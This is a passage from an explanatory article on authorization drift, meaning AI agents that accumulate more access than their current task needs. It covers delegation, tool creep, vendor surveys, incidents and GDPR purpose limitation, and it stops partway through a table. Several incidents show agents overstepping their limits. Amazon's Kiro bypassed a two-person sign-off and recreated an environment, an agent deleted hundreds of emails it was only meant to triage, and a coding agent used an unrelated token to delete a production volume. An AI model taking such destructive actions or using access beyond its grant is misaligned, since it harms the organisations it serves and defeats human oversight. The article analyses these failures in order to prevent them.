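# Keeping an AI agent's authority bound to the purpose it was granted for

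## How an agent comes to hold more authority than its task needs

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by acting in other systems. It may read a mailbox, query a database, change a file or pay a bill. Each of these actions requires access, which people normally grant with a particular job in mind. When the job changes or ends, the access often stays the same or grows, and after some months the agent can do many things that nobody decided it should be able to do.

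Suppose that in January a company sets up an agent to match incoming invoices to its purchase orders, the records of what it ordered and at what price. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and from whom its authority comes. (Computer security has long used the word more broadly, and in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) any entity that receives authorisations is a principal, including the agent.) *Delegation* is the company's granting of part of its authority to the agent, and the agent may delegate in turn by handing a piece of the work to another agent. A *tool* is an outside function that an agent can call. This agent has four tools, which let it read invoices, read purchase orders, write match results to the ledger, and message the accounts staff when something does not match. To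 call a tool, the agent presents a *credential*, which is a key, token or certificate proving that it may use the service. The credential's *scope* is the list of operations it permits.

An access token's scope can be much wider than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that a user's classic token for the code-hosting service GitHub, with the "repo" scope, gives an agent access to roughly 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. A user who only wants a bug report summarised still gives the agent all of this access.

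The standard rule against excess authority is *least privilege*. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a 1995 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains it as granting users "only those accesses they need to perform their official duties". Duties are a coarser measure than tasks, though. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the stricter ideal of limiting privilege to a single task back to Saltzer and Schroeder. It says organisations settled for limiting privilege by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions every time the employee switched tasks.

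### The question that access control leaves out

When an agent calls a tool, authentication establishes who is acting. In most systems, authorization checks only whether the credential's scope permits the requested operation. Systems usually don't record the purpose for which someone granted the permission.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of the scope "files.read". This scope lets its holder read files, but it doesn't specify the task, which documents are relevant, who may receive the contents, how many calls are allowed, or when the job is finished. The review found a similar gap in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed cloud platform. Every call there passes through a permission check, but the check considers the agent's service role and the requested action, not the human the agent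 is working for.

Failing to record the purpose of access matters less with human staff. A clerk who can open every invoice generally knows why she has that access, and her manager can ask her. But a service that receives an agent's token has no information beyond the token about why the agent has access.

Ordinary access control could partly account for purpose, at least in principle. Attribute-based access control decides each request on facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances, and purpose could be one of those facts. Surapani and colleagues object to this on the grounds of where that fact would come from. If the surrounding system cannot supply a trustworthy purpose, the rule either refuses too many requests or relies on a statement from the model it is supposed to govern. An agent that wrote "invoice matching" in the purpose field of every request would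 pass every check. The limitation is therefore more the lack of a reliable record of purpose than the logic of access control. Such a record is lacking even where the law requires one, as the principle of purpose limitation does for personal data.

### Authorization drift

Surapani and colleagues call the resulting failure "authority drift". By the time a call reaches the tool, the permission behind it is broader than what the user granted when the task began, harder to trace back to anyone, or less tightly limited in time. All three could happen with the invoice agent. Its permission is broader if the credential for reading purchase orders also allows it to edit them. It is harder to trace if the ledger shows that "finance-agent" made an entry but no one can tell who requested it. It is less tightly limited in time if access meant for clearing January's backlog still works in June.

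Their definition starts the clock at the beginning of one task. Many agents stay in service across a long run of tasks, so the clock has to run longer. *Authorization drift*, in this wider sense, is the growth over time of a gap between what an agent can do and what it was authorised to do it for. In the notation of Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, let $A_t$ be the set of permissions an agent can reach at time $t$, and $P_t^*$ the smallest set its work requires at that time. The excess is

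$$A_t \setminus P_t^*,$$

everything in the first set that is not in the second. It grows when $A_t$ gains a member. It also grows when $P_t^*$ loses one, and a log of permission changes will not reveal that, because no permission changed.

Drift begins when either the agent's authority or its purpose changes without a corresponding change in the other. Giving the agent more tools is not drift if the company openly decides that it should now handle supplier disputes and works out afresh what that job requires.

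### Four routes

An agent can end up with more authority than its task needs when it is reused for a new task and keeps its old permissions. NIST's 1995 handbook described the same problem in employees, using "authorization creep" for when they change positions and keep the access rights of the old one. Reassigning an agent is even easier, since it may take only one sentence. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, uses "privilege drift" for a permission that was granted for one purpose and silently comes to cover another. It observes that agents that start afresh each time avoid this only because their permissions reset between tasks. The NIST handbook also noted that when access requests are handled slowly, people ask for more than they need in case they need it later. People facing such delays are probably also tempted to reuse an agent that already has working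 credentials.

The second route is onward delegation. The usual safeguard is *attenuation*, which means narrowing authority at each hand-over so that the recipient never holds more than the giver. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats this as the defining constraint on delegated identity, requiring each hop to narrow the permitted actions and never widen them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a more exact limit, asking that the recipient get only the resources its sub-task requires. An agent that copies its whole authority to a helper has widened nothing but has still given the helper too much. Surapani and colleagues add that context is lost along the chain. The first agent summarises the user's request, the second receives only part of the summary, and the tool at the end receives a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The call is properly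 authenticated but no longer connected to anything a person asked for.

The first hand-over, from a person to an agent, can go wrong in the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access. That access gave Kiro the engineer's standing in an approval process, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours.

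Authority can also grow through an agent's tools. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments, which Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift. This can happen even when no one adds a tool, because the operator of a tool server can change what an existing tool does or how it is described. The agent can then do more without any new release of its own code. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval, or a fresh scope, whenever a tool is added or changed. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a corresponding lapse on the organisation's side, called "internal drift", which involves no attacker. Team membership changes, records of who may see what go out of date, and staff update an agent's configuration without reviewing its authorisation.

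The last way an agent comes to hold excess authority is by keeping access after the purpose for it has ended. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, with each step needing one permission. The excess at each step is the number of permissions the agent can reach but does not need for that step. If the agent holds all three throughout, the total excess is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission instead lapses when its step ends, the total is zero. Granting permissions later therefore halves the excess, but in both of the first two cases the agent can still read and configure at the final step, when it no longer needs to do either.

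The same pattern appeared when they replayed 12 workflows they had built. Total excess averaged 117 permission-steps under full access, 26 when the agent held exactly what the whole task required, and 13 when permissions arrived on demand. In all three cases, 13 of those permission-steps came after a permission's last use. They knew in advance what these tidy workflows would need, so the figures are weak evidence about real deployments, but the reasoning still applies there. Choosing the initial scope well does not remove authority that the agent keeps after last using it. An expiry date on the token helps only partly, since the task may finish long before the token expires.

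### Overstepping within an unchanged purpose

An agent can also misbehave when neither its grant nor its purpose has changed. Confusingly, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same term for this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it needs. The agent then queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox, because the extra material would improve the draft. On their benchmark, which was designed to tempt models to overstep, the models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs.

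Wang and colleagues distinguish the two failures in their catalogue of 695 publicly reported incidents. They coded 261 as boundary violations, in which the agent went beyond what the user had delegated in the current task, and 44 as overextension of delegated authority, in which permissions given for one purpose spread to broader activities. The counts include only incidents that reached public databases, so they don't measure how common either failure is. Slow growth in permissions that has not yet hurt anyone is unlikely to be reported.

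The two problems need different remedies. Better training might stop the mailbox search but would not remove a forgotten payment permission, and withdrawing that permission would not make the agent more careful with the ones it keeps. The problems also compound each other, because surplus permissions give an agent more ways to overstep. The email benchmark gave its agents more tools than the task required in order to create that opportunity, and authorization drift produces the same surplus by accident.

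### The invoice agent, from four tools to nine

The company's agent does its January job well, which is why people find more for it to do.

| Month | What changes | Tools added | Tools | Pairs of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company authorises the agent to match invoices to purchase orders | Read invoices; read purchase orders; write match results to the ledger; message accounts staff | 4 | 6 |
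| April | Accounts staff reuse it for supplier disputes | Read supplier correspondence; email suppliers; edit supplier records | 7 | 21 |
| July | It gains the means to settle disputes | Issue payments | 8 | 28 |
| October | The head of purchasing inherits it | Search the contracts archive | 9 | 36 |

Each addition has a sensible reason, and a manager reviewing any one of them would probably approve it. By October, the manager who set up the agent has moved on. The new owner wants the agent mainly for disputes and has no particular reason to ask why it can write to the ledger.

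The number of pairs among $n$ tools is $n(n-1)/2$, so going from four tools to nine raises the number of pairs from 6 to 36. Of the 30 new pairs, 10 join two added tools and 20 join an added tool to one from January. Someone who reviews each new tool on its own makes five decisions and examines none of these pairs. The January tools are not reviewed again, although each can now be combined with eight others instead of three.

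In January the agent wrote match results, recording whether an invoice was in order, and a person paid it. The July change gave the agent both tasks. NIST uses almost this case to explain separation of duties, in which one person initiates a request for payment and another authorises it. Combining the tools for editing supplier records and issuing payments is worse if the records include bank details, because the agent could then send money to any account. An agent that can search contracts and email suppliers could tell one supplier what another charges. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this last problem, in which a file reader and a web client each pass their own security check but together can send an internal document outside the organisation. The paper cites tests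 of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities involved a combination of tools.

Most pairs are still harmless. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 651 agent skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and scripts. Each had passed inspection alone. An automatic scanner flagged 22 per cent of the 211,575 possible pairs, but human auditors who checked a sample of the flagged pairs confirmed a real risk in only about one in five. From this, the researchers estimate that roughly 4 per cent of all pairs are risky. That rate comes from a public registry of skills and should not be applied to a finance department, where several of the tools handle money. Even so, it suggests that a reviewer has to find a few dangerous combinations among many harmless ones, and that checking one item at a time will not reveal them.

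Checking every pair of tools would not be enough either. Schneider and colleagues describe three tools, each allowed to run in two of three network zones. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone admits all three. In a more concrete case, the invoice agent reads an email in which a supplier appears to announce a new bank account, updates the supplier's record, and pays the next invoice. If the agent lacked any one of those three tools, the fraud would need a person's help to succeed. The number of possible sets of three tools grew from 4 for the January agent to 84 for the October agent.

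## What surveys, measurements and incidents show about agents in use

No one seems to have directly counted how many working agents hold more authority than their tasks need. A count would require a list of each agent's permissions and a record of what its current task requires, and most systems don't keep that record. The evidence consists instead of surveys of managers, a large study of the tools available to agents, and incident reports. It makes it likely that excess authority is common, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate.

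Much of this material comes from companies with something to sell. Surapani and colleagues kept vendor marketing out of their review and cited industry reports only for statistics that had no peer-reviewed alternative. Peer-reviewed figures on how often agents exceed their authority are mostly lacking too, so it matters who paid for each survey and exactly what respondents were asked.

### Acting out of scope and holding too much access

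Some of the most widely repeated figures of 2026 come from *Agents Without Guardrails*, a report that the research and consulting firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) prepared for Cequence Security in August. Cequence sells protection for applications and AI agents. EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 71 per cent of them worked for organisations headquartered in North America.

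Of these respondents, 65 per cent reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, with 29 per cent reporting a measurable effect on the organisation and 36 per cent a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action.

The question covers both failures that the previous section distinguished. An agent that searches a manager's mailbox to improve a draft would count, and so would an agent that uses a payment permission left over from an old job, although only the second is authorization drift.

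The 65 per cent is also a share of organisations, and one agent is enough to put an organisation in it. Suppose every agent has the same chance $p$ of acting out of scope over some period, independently of the others. The chance that a firm with $n$ agents sees at least one case is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

That comes to 65 per cent for 10 agents with $p$ = 10 per cent, and 63 per cent for 100 agents with $p$ = 1 per cent. So EMA's result could reflect a failure rate of one agent in ten or one in a hundred, depending on how many agents these firms run.

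Reports of no incident are also weak evidence. In the same sample, 47 per cent had no automated, central inventory of their agents, and 46 per cent could not easily and completely produce a record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. Yet only 1 per cent were unsure whether an agent had ever acted out of scope. Some of the people who answered "no" probably had no way of finding out.

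News coverage has also misreported one of the survey's figures. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* presents 29.2 per cent as a share of the affected companies, which would be about 19 per cent of the sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* puts near misses at 35.6 per cent. Both figures must be shares of everyone surveyed, because they add up to 64.8 per cent, which rounds to the 65 per cent in that title.

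EMA also asked about the access agents hold, which is more closely related to drift. Ninety-four per cent of respondents said they were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than needed. But only 33 per cent said that new agents received just the access their task required, while 38 per cent gave broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* uses this contrast as its headline.

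The 94 per cent does not contradict the 65 per cent, because the first concerns what agents can do and the second what they did. The 94 per cent is harder to reconcile with the 33 per cent, since at least 61 per cent of respondents must have been confident about their agents' access without saying that new agents start with only what they need. Some of these respondents may still be consistent, for example if they grant broad access at first and rely on a later review to reduce it. Others may judge need by the agent's general job, which is a looser standard than its current task.

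EMA's answers about practice are probably its most reliable results, because a manager can know how the organisation sets up new agents without having detected any misconduct, and has little reason to invent an unflattering answer. The answers suggest that many agents start with more authority than they need, even before reuse or delegation adds to it. Only 34 per cent said they evaluated authorisation when an agent attempted a specific action, while 38 per cent relied on periodic policy reviews and 21 per cent on standing permissions.

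EMA also has data on how organisations control the growth of agents' authority through tools. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a post on Cequence's site, reports that 56 per cent of organisations limit agents to an approved list of outside tool connections. Cequence's release adds that 49 per cent of those organisations, or about 27 per cent of the sample, have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list. At the other organisations with a list, approval may be a one-time decision about a tool that its operator can later change.

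The figures on abandoned projects are much weaker, although leftover access is the clearest form of drift. Cequence states that 31 per cent of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned" and that many left behind credentials nobody cleaned up. According to TechInformed, respondents were asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that never reached production. Nineteen per cent said their organisations had paused them indefinitely, and 12 per cent said they had discontinued or abandoned them. The 31 per cent is therefore a share of respondents and can't be converted into a share of pilots. Cequence gives no number for the leftover credentials.

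### Authority that organisations widened on purpose

A survey by Illumio found that 70 per cent of organisations let AI act without human sign-off and that 49 per cent can audit everything it does. Illumio is a security company that sells network segmentation, software that limits which systems can reach each other. The survey's figures began to circulate in October 2026, and it covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*.

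*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) gives a fuller wording of the first item. Seventy per cent of firms reported that AI now decides or does things that would have needed a person's approval the year before. A firm could say yes even if it had only stopped requiring approval for meeting invitations. It also isn't drift if a firm openly decides to change an agent's job and changes its permissions to match. The result shows that agents' authority changed within a year at most of these firms, but not whether anyone reconsidered the rest of the agents' access at the time.

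Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, suggested why they might not have. He told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His employer profits from restrictions, but his account is plausible and consistent with EMA's survey, in which 38 per cent start agents on broad standing access.

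Illumio's respondents mostly agreed with him in principle, with 69 per cent saying that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only 25 per cent named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls for AI. That figure may overstate neglect, because a firm could define permitted actions and still rank two other controls higher. More worrying, 26 per cent were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, which could let an agent's authority grow without any person's approval.

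84 per cent of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This is the most useful result for interpreting other surveys, because the same people answered both questions and the narrower one lowered the figure by 35 points.

### Results that range from 47 to 98 per cent

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published two surveys in 2026. For one, sponsored by Token Security, it questioned 418 IT and security professionals in January, and nearly two-thirds reported incidents related to agents in the past year, according to The Paypers. The other was sponsored by the security firm Zenity. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the April announcement of its results, puts the share reporting an incident involving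 an agent in the past year at 47 per cent. Differences in the samples or the questions must account for most of the gap, since agents did not become that much safer in a few months.

Other surveys reported far higher rates. Trellix, another security company, surveyed 600 chief information security officers and found what it calls agent insider risk at 95 per cent of companies, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. Economist Enterprise, with support from the data security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers in nine countries. According to a release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, 98 per cent of organisations had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident.

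| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
| Zenity | Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% |
| Token Security | Security incidents related to AI agents in the past year | Nearly two-thirds |
| Cequence Security | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, near misses included | 65% |
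| Illumio | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| Trellix | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% |
| Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Some of the spread comes from how broad each question is. Illumio's 76 per cent includes "warning signs", and its most common item, at 35 per cent, was AI making a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, which could happen without an agent taking any action. Fewer respondents reported the items closest to excess authority: 26 per cent said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, 24 per cent that AI had accessed data it should not have reached, and 24 per cent that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. The samples also differ. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise survey already ran agents in live environments, whereas some of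 EMA's respondents were still evaluating them.

A sponsor's interest can influence a survey through the choice of question, even when the counting is honest. SailPoint, which sells identity security software, surveyed 340 senior leaders and announced that 79 per cent of enterprises run agents in production, while 2 per cent have identity security tools designed specifically to govern them. The company unveiled new products for governing agents in the same announcement (Sugue, 2026, *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security*). The 2 per cent covers only firms that own a certain type of product, so it could exclude a firm that controls its agents carefully with its ordinary access system. Similarly, Dasher, Cequence's vice president of marketing, relays EMA's advice to authorise each action as it happens, and then introduces a Cequence product that does this.

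Self-reporting can overstate or understate incidents. A security chief may have reason to mention every near miss to win a larger budget, or to mention few to avoid blame. People also cannot report what they have not noticed. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 23 per cent of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik's research unit claimed full visibility into their agents, and that the unit itself thought this was probably an over-estimate. A sponsor's preference for alarming questions may inflate the incident figures while poor detection deflates them, and the published results don't show which effect is larger.

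The surveys also cannot establish a trend. Tech Edition (2025) reported an earlier SailPoint survey in which 80 per cent of respondents had seen agents take unintended actions. EMA's figure a year later, for agents acting out of scope, was 65 per cent. The difference much more likely reflects the broader category of "unintended actions" than any improvement in agents.

### What agents can reach

Evidence from software itself avoids some of these problems. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. They came from 19,388 servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, often for a single service such as a calendar or a code repository.

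Stein had a language model sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from two public software registries. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

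General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or run arbitrary code, also rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads. They matter here because their permissions contain little information about purpose. Permission to use a browser covers reading a help page, buying a ticket and deleting an account, whereas a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear use. Stein also counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

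These figures do not measure drift. Downloads count installations, and one developer may install the same server on many temporary machines without ever calling a tool. The figures leave out private tools and the ready-made connectors that chatbot companies supply, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About 90 per cent of server downloads were for software development and other IT work, so they are weak evidence about agents in a finance department. Stein recorded each server at a single date, so the study cannot show whether existing servers gained functions after people approved them.

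The matched servers offered 42,498 tools, an average of 11 each, and Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. This is a crude measure of use, but it may describe access more accurately, because a person who installs a server for one function will often give the agent the others as well, unless someone switches them off. The number of tools varies widely between servers, but the average suggests how an agent can begin its first task with several tools it does not need.

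The available numbers on the machine accounts and keys that agents use are weaker still. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them, and that 51 per cent of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived ones. Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, attributes the first figure to the security foundation OWASP but gives no sample or method for it, and names no source for the second. Kolhe also writes that non-human identities, which include every service account and automated key, outnumber human ones by 144 to 1, but later gives the same ratio for AI agents to humans "in some organizations". These figures shouldn't count as evidence of how common drift is.

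A sound measurement of excess permissions would compare those an account holds with those it used over, say, 90 days. The result would still be approximate. It may count a permission as excess when an agent needs it only to close the books each December. It may also miss a permission that an agent given a new job still uses every day, but for something nobody authorised.

Phone apps were gaining authority through updates long before anyone installed tools for an agent. An Android app must declare the permissions it wants, and an update can add to the list. Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed popular apps through successive versions in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012). The apps tended to use more permissions over time, and a growing percentage were overprivileged, meaning that they requested permissions their code did not use. Researchers can tell at least roughly which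 permissions an app needs by reading its code, but they cannot learn what an agent needs by inspecting its software, because that depends on what someone has asked it to do.

### Incidents, and whether they were drift

Kolhe calls the August 2025 breach at the software company Salesloft a "textbook case" of authorization drift. The product involved, Drift, connects an AI marketing chat agent to a customer's accounts at Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services using OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. By Kolhe's account, attackers entered Salesloft's code repository between March and June 2025, then moved to Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. In August they used the tokens, many of which were months old but still worked, to take business contacts, Salesforce data and internal keys. The breach exposed more than 700 organisations.

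Each token was originally granted to let the chat product work with a customer's records. For a customer still using the product in August, that purpose had not ended and the token was meant to be valid, so taking it was ordinary credential theft. The term "drift" would fit customers who had stopped using the product without removing its access, but Kolhe gives no number for them. He writes that "the business need had ended" but offers no evidence that this was true of the affected companies, and a token's age does not establish it.

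Revoking access when their contracts ended would have protected former customers. For current customers, a narrower scope would have reduced what a thief could fetch. Short-lived tokens would have limited how long a stolen token worked, but would not have stopped an intruder who could still obtain new ones.

An older case at Microsoft fits the definition better, although it involved no AI agent. In January 2024, Microsoft published guidance for incident responders that described how a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard broke into an old test account. The group then took control of a legacy test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment and used that access to reach corporate email, including that of senior leaders.

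The application was meant for testing, but it remained in place after the testing ended and kept its access to unrelated systems. The intruders got in through theft, and the leftover access let them reach executives' mail from an unimportant account. Retiring the application when the testing ended would have closed that path. An access review might have closed it later, if the reviewer had asked why a test application needed access to the corporate environment. A shorter credential lifetime would have done less, because an application that renews its credentials automatically can stay active for years after it is last needed.

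The third case involved no break-in. *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, a post by the identity software company Zitadel, recounts how a safety researcher asked an agent in February 2026 to check her inbox and suggest emails to delete or archive, without doing either itself. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. As the session grew long, the software condensed the earlier conversation to save space. The summary omitted her restriction, and the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

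The agent had the same access before and after the summary. That access was too wide from the start, since an assistant that only makes suggestions needs to read mail but not delete it. The purpose also stayed the same, because the researcher never withdrew her instruction, but the summary removed the only record of it that affected the agent's behaviour. The agent therefore overstepped a purpose that had not changed, and a permission it did not need made this possible. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions however badly the software summarised the conversation. So would a rule, enforced outside the conversation, requiring the user to approve each deletion.

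Zitadel also describes a case from April 2026 in which an agent used authority granted for another purpose. A coding agent was debugging a staging environment, a test copy of a live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched the local files and found an unrelated token with access to the whole infrastructure interface of Railway, a cloud hosting company. It used the token to delete a production volume, which took nine seconds. Railway concluded that the token should never have had such broad access and that destructive calls need to be reversible. The agent had access to a broad credential that its task gave it no reason to use, even though no outsider had stolen anything and the task had not expanded.

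Cases like these can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often. The catalogue of 695 incidents has the same limit, because nobody records the agents that held the same surplus access without trouble. The number of incidents also depends on the unit, since the Salesloft breach is one event if counted by cause and more than 700 if counted by affected organisation. Estimating the frequency would require sampling agents regardless of whether anything had gone wrong, and checking each agent's permissions against its current job.

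## What the law requires when a purpose changes

Most access systems do not record what an agent's access is for, but European law requires organisations to be able to state and justify their purposes for handling personal data. The main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). They bind the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. *Processing* covers nearly anything done with the data, including storing it. The company that runs the invoice agent is a controller, and the agent is one of the means it uses to process data.

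### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. This principle, called *purpose limitation*, refers to the purposes the controller had when it collected the data. If the company recorded a supplier's contact details in 2019, the agent's use of them must be compatible with the company's purpose in 2019, whatever purpose a manager wrote when setting up the agent in January.

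European data protection authorities have long taken "specified" to mean detailed enough to tell which uses fall within the purpose. In their view, phrases such as "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. "Explicit" means the controller has stated the purpose clearly enough for its own staff, the regulator and the people concerned to understand it the same way. A "legitimate" purpose must also comply with the rest of the law, including employment and consumer law.

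Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation rule, limits the data to what those purposes require. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows all of these principles. If a regulator asked why the invoice agent can read supplier correspondence, the company would have to give a reason and evidence to support it.

### When a new purpose is compatible

A new purpose is not automatically unlawful. Article 6(4) lists five factors that a controller must consider in deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one:

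- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health, other sensitive matters or criminal convictions;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

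The list is open-ended, and the article sets no weights for the factors and no threshold for passing. European authorities treat the test as an overall judgement in which good safeguards can partly make up for a weaker link between the old and new purposes. They also compare the substance of the two purposes, not just the written descriptions, because a purely textual comparison would reward controllers for drafting the original purpose loosely. This approach is sensible, but two competent lawyers could reach different answers on the same facts.

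A controller can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose. It can also do so if EU or national law provides for the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as preventing crime. Article 5(1)(b) treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has appropriate safeguards. The company could not use the statistics exception to decide which sole traders to stop buying from, because the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, rule out using statistical results to support decisions about particular individuals.

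### Digi and the forgotten test database

The principle of *storage limitation* in Article 5(1)(e) also bars a controller from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purposes require. The leading case on how this rule relates to purpose limitation arose from a server fault.

In April 2018 Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to fix a fault. It forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi that he had gained access to data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, then about €248,000, for breaching purpose limitation and storage limitation. Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest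 court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

Digi said the copy was meant to keep subscriber data accessible until the errors were corrected, so it served the original purpose of performing subscription contracts. If that were right, there would have been no new purpose to assess for compatibility. The authority said that testing and fixing errors was a separate purpose. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU used the authority's narrower description but still saw a specific link between the two purposes, because errors in the database could harm the service customers had paid for. It said that the compatibility factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link", and that customers would not be surprised by this use of their data. It left the final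 decision on compatibility to the Hungarian court.

The CJEU's ruling on storage was less favourable to Digi. The court held that processing that is lawful at first can become unlawful once the data are no longer needed, and that the controller must then erase them. Digi said it had kept the copy through an oversight, but the court found this irrelevant.

The lawyer Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court then found no breach of purpose limitation but upheld the breach of storage limitation, and that the authority reduced the fine to 80 million forints. In setting that amount, the authority considered late deletion and also poor security, including a vulnerability that had been known for nine years. Halász also reports that the Budapest court thought satisfying even one of the five factors may be enough. That view is hard to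 reconcile with the CJEU's instruction to apply the factors in the light of all the circumstances, and a company elsewhere would be unwise to rely on it.

Digi's test database closely resembles an agent's leftover access. Someone created it for a good reason, the reason ended, and nobody decided to keep it. But storage limitation applies only to data, not to permissions. If the invoice agent copied invoices into its own memory in January, the company must delete those copies when it no longer needs them. But the company stores no extra data if the agent merely keeps a working credential for a database that must be maintained anyway. Article 25 of the GDPR is more useful for permissions because it covers how accessible data are as well as how long they are kept. It requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. A forgotten permission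 to read personal data could therefore breach Article 25 even if the database itself is lawful.

### The invoice agent takes on supplier disputes

In April, accounts staff began using the invoice agent for supplier disputes and gave it access to supplier correspondence. The GDPR covers only some of the information the agent now handles, because it protects only natural persons. A sole trader's prices and bank account are personal data, as are the name and remarks of the person who answers a supplier's emails, but a limited company's prices and bank account are not.

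A change in the agent's purpose may not change the purpose for which the data is used. If staff had always used supplier correspondence to settle disputes, having an agent read it instead of a clerk creates no new purpose under the GDPR. In a similar example from *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), an agent replaces the employee who arranged an organisation's travel and consults the same services, so the data processing is the same as before. An agent can therefore gain a new job and three new tools without anyone having to apply the compatibility test. Data minimisation still applies, but purpose limitation imposes little further restriction.

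The invoices could be different if the company collected the contact details on them only to process payment. Using those details in a dispute would then be a new purpose, and the five factors would apply. The table below compares that use with a request the head of purchasing might make in October, to rank suppliers' account managers by how easily they give way in negotiations.

| Factor | Disputing the invoice the data came from | Ranking account managers |
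|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since the dispute is about whether the invoice is right | Weak, since paying an invoice does not involve assessing the person who sent it |
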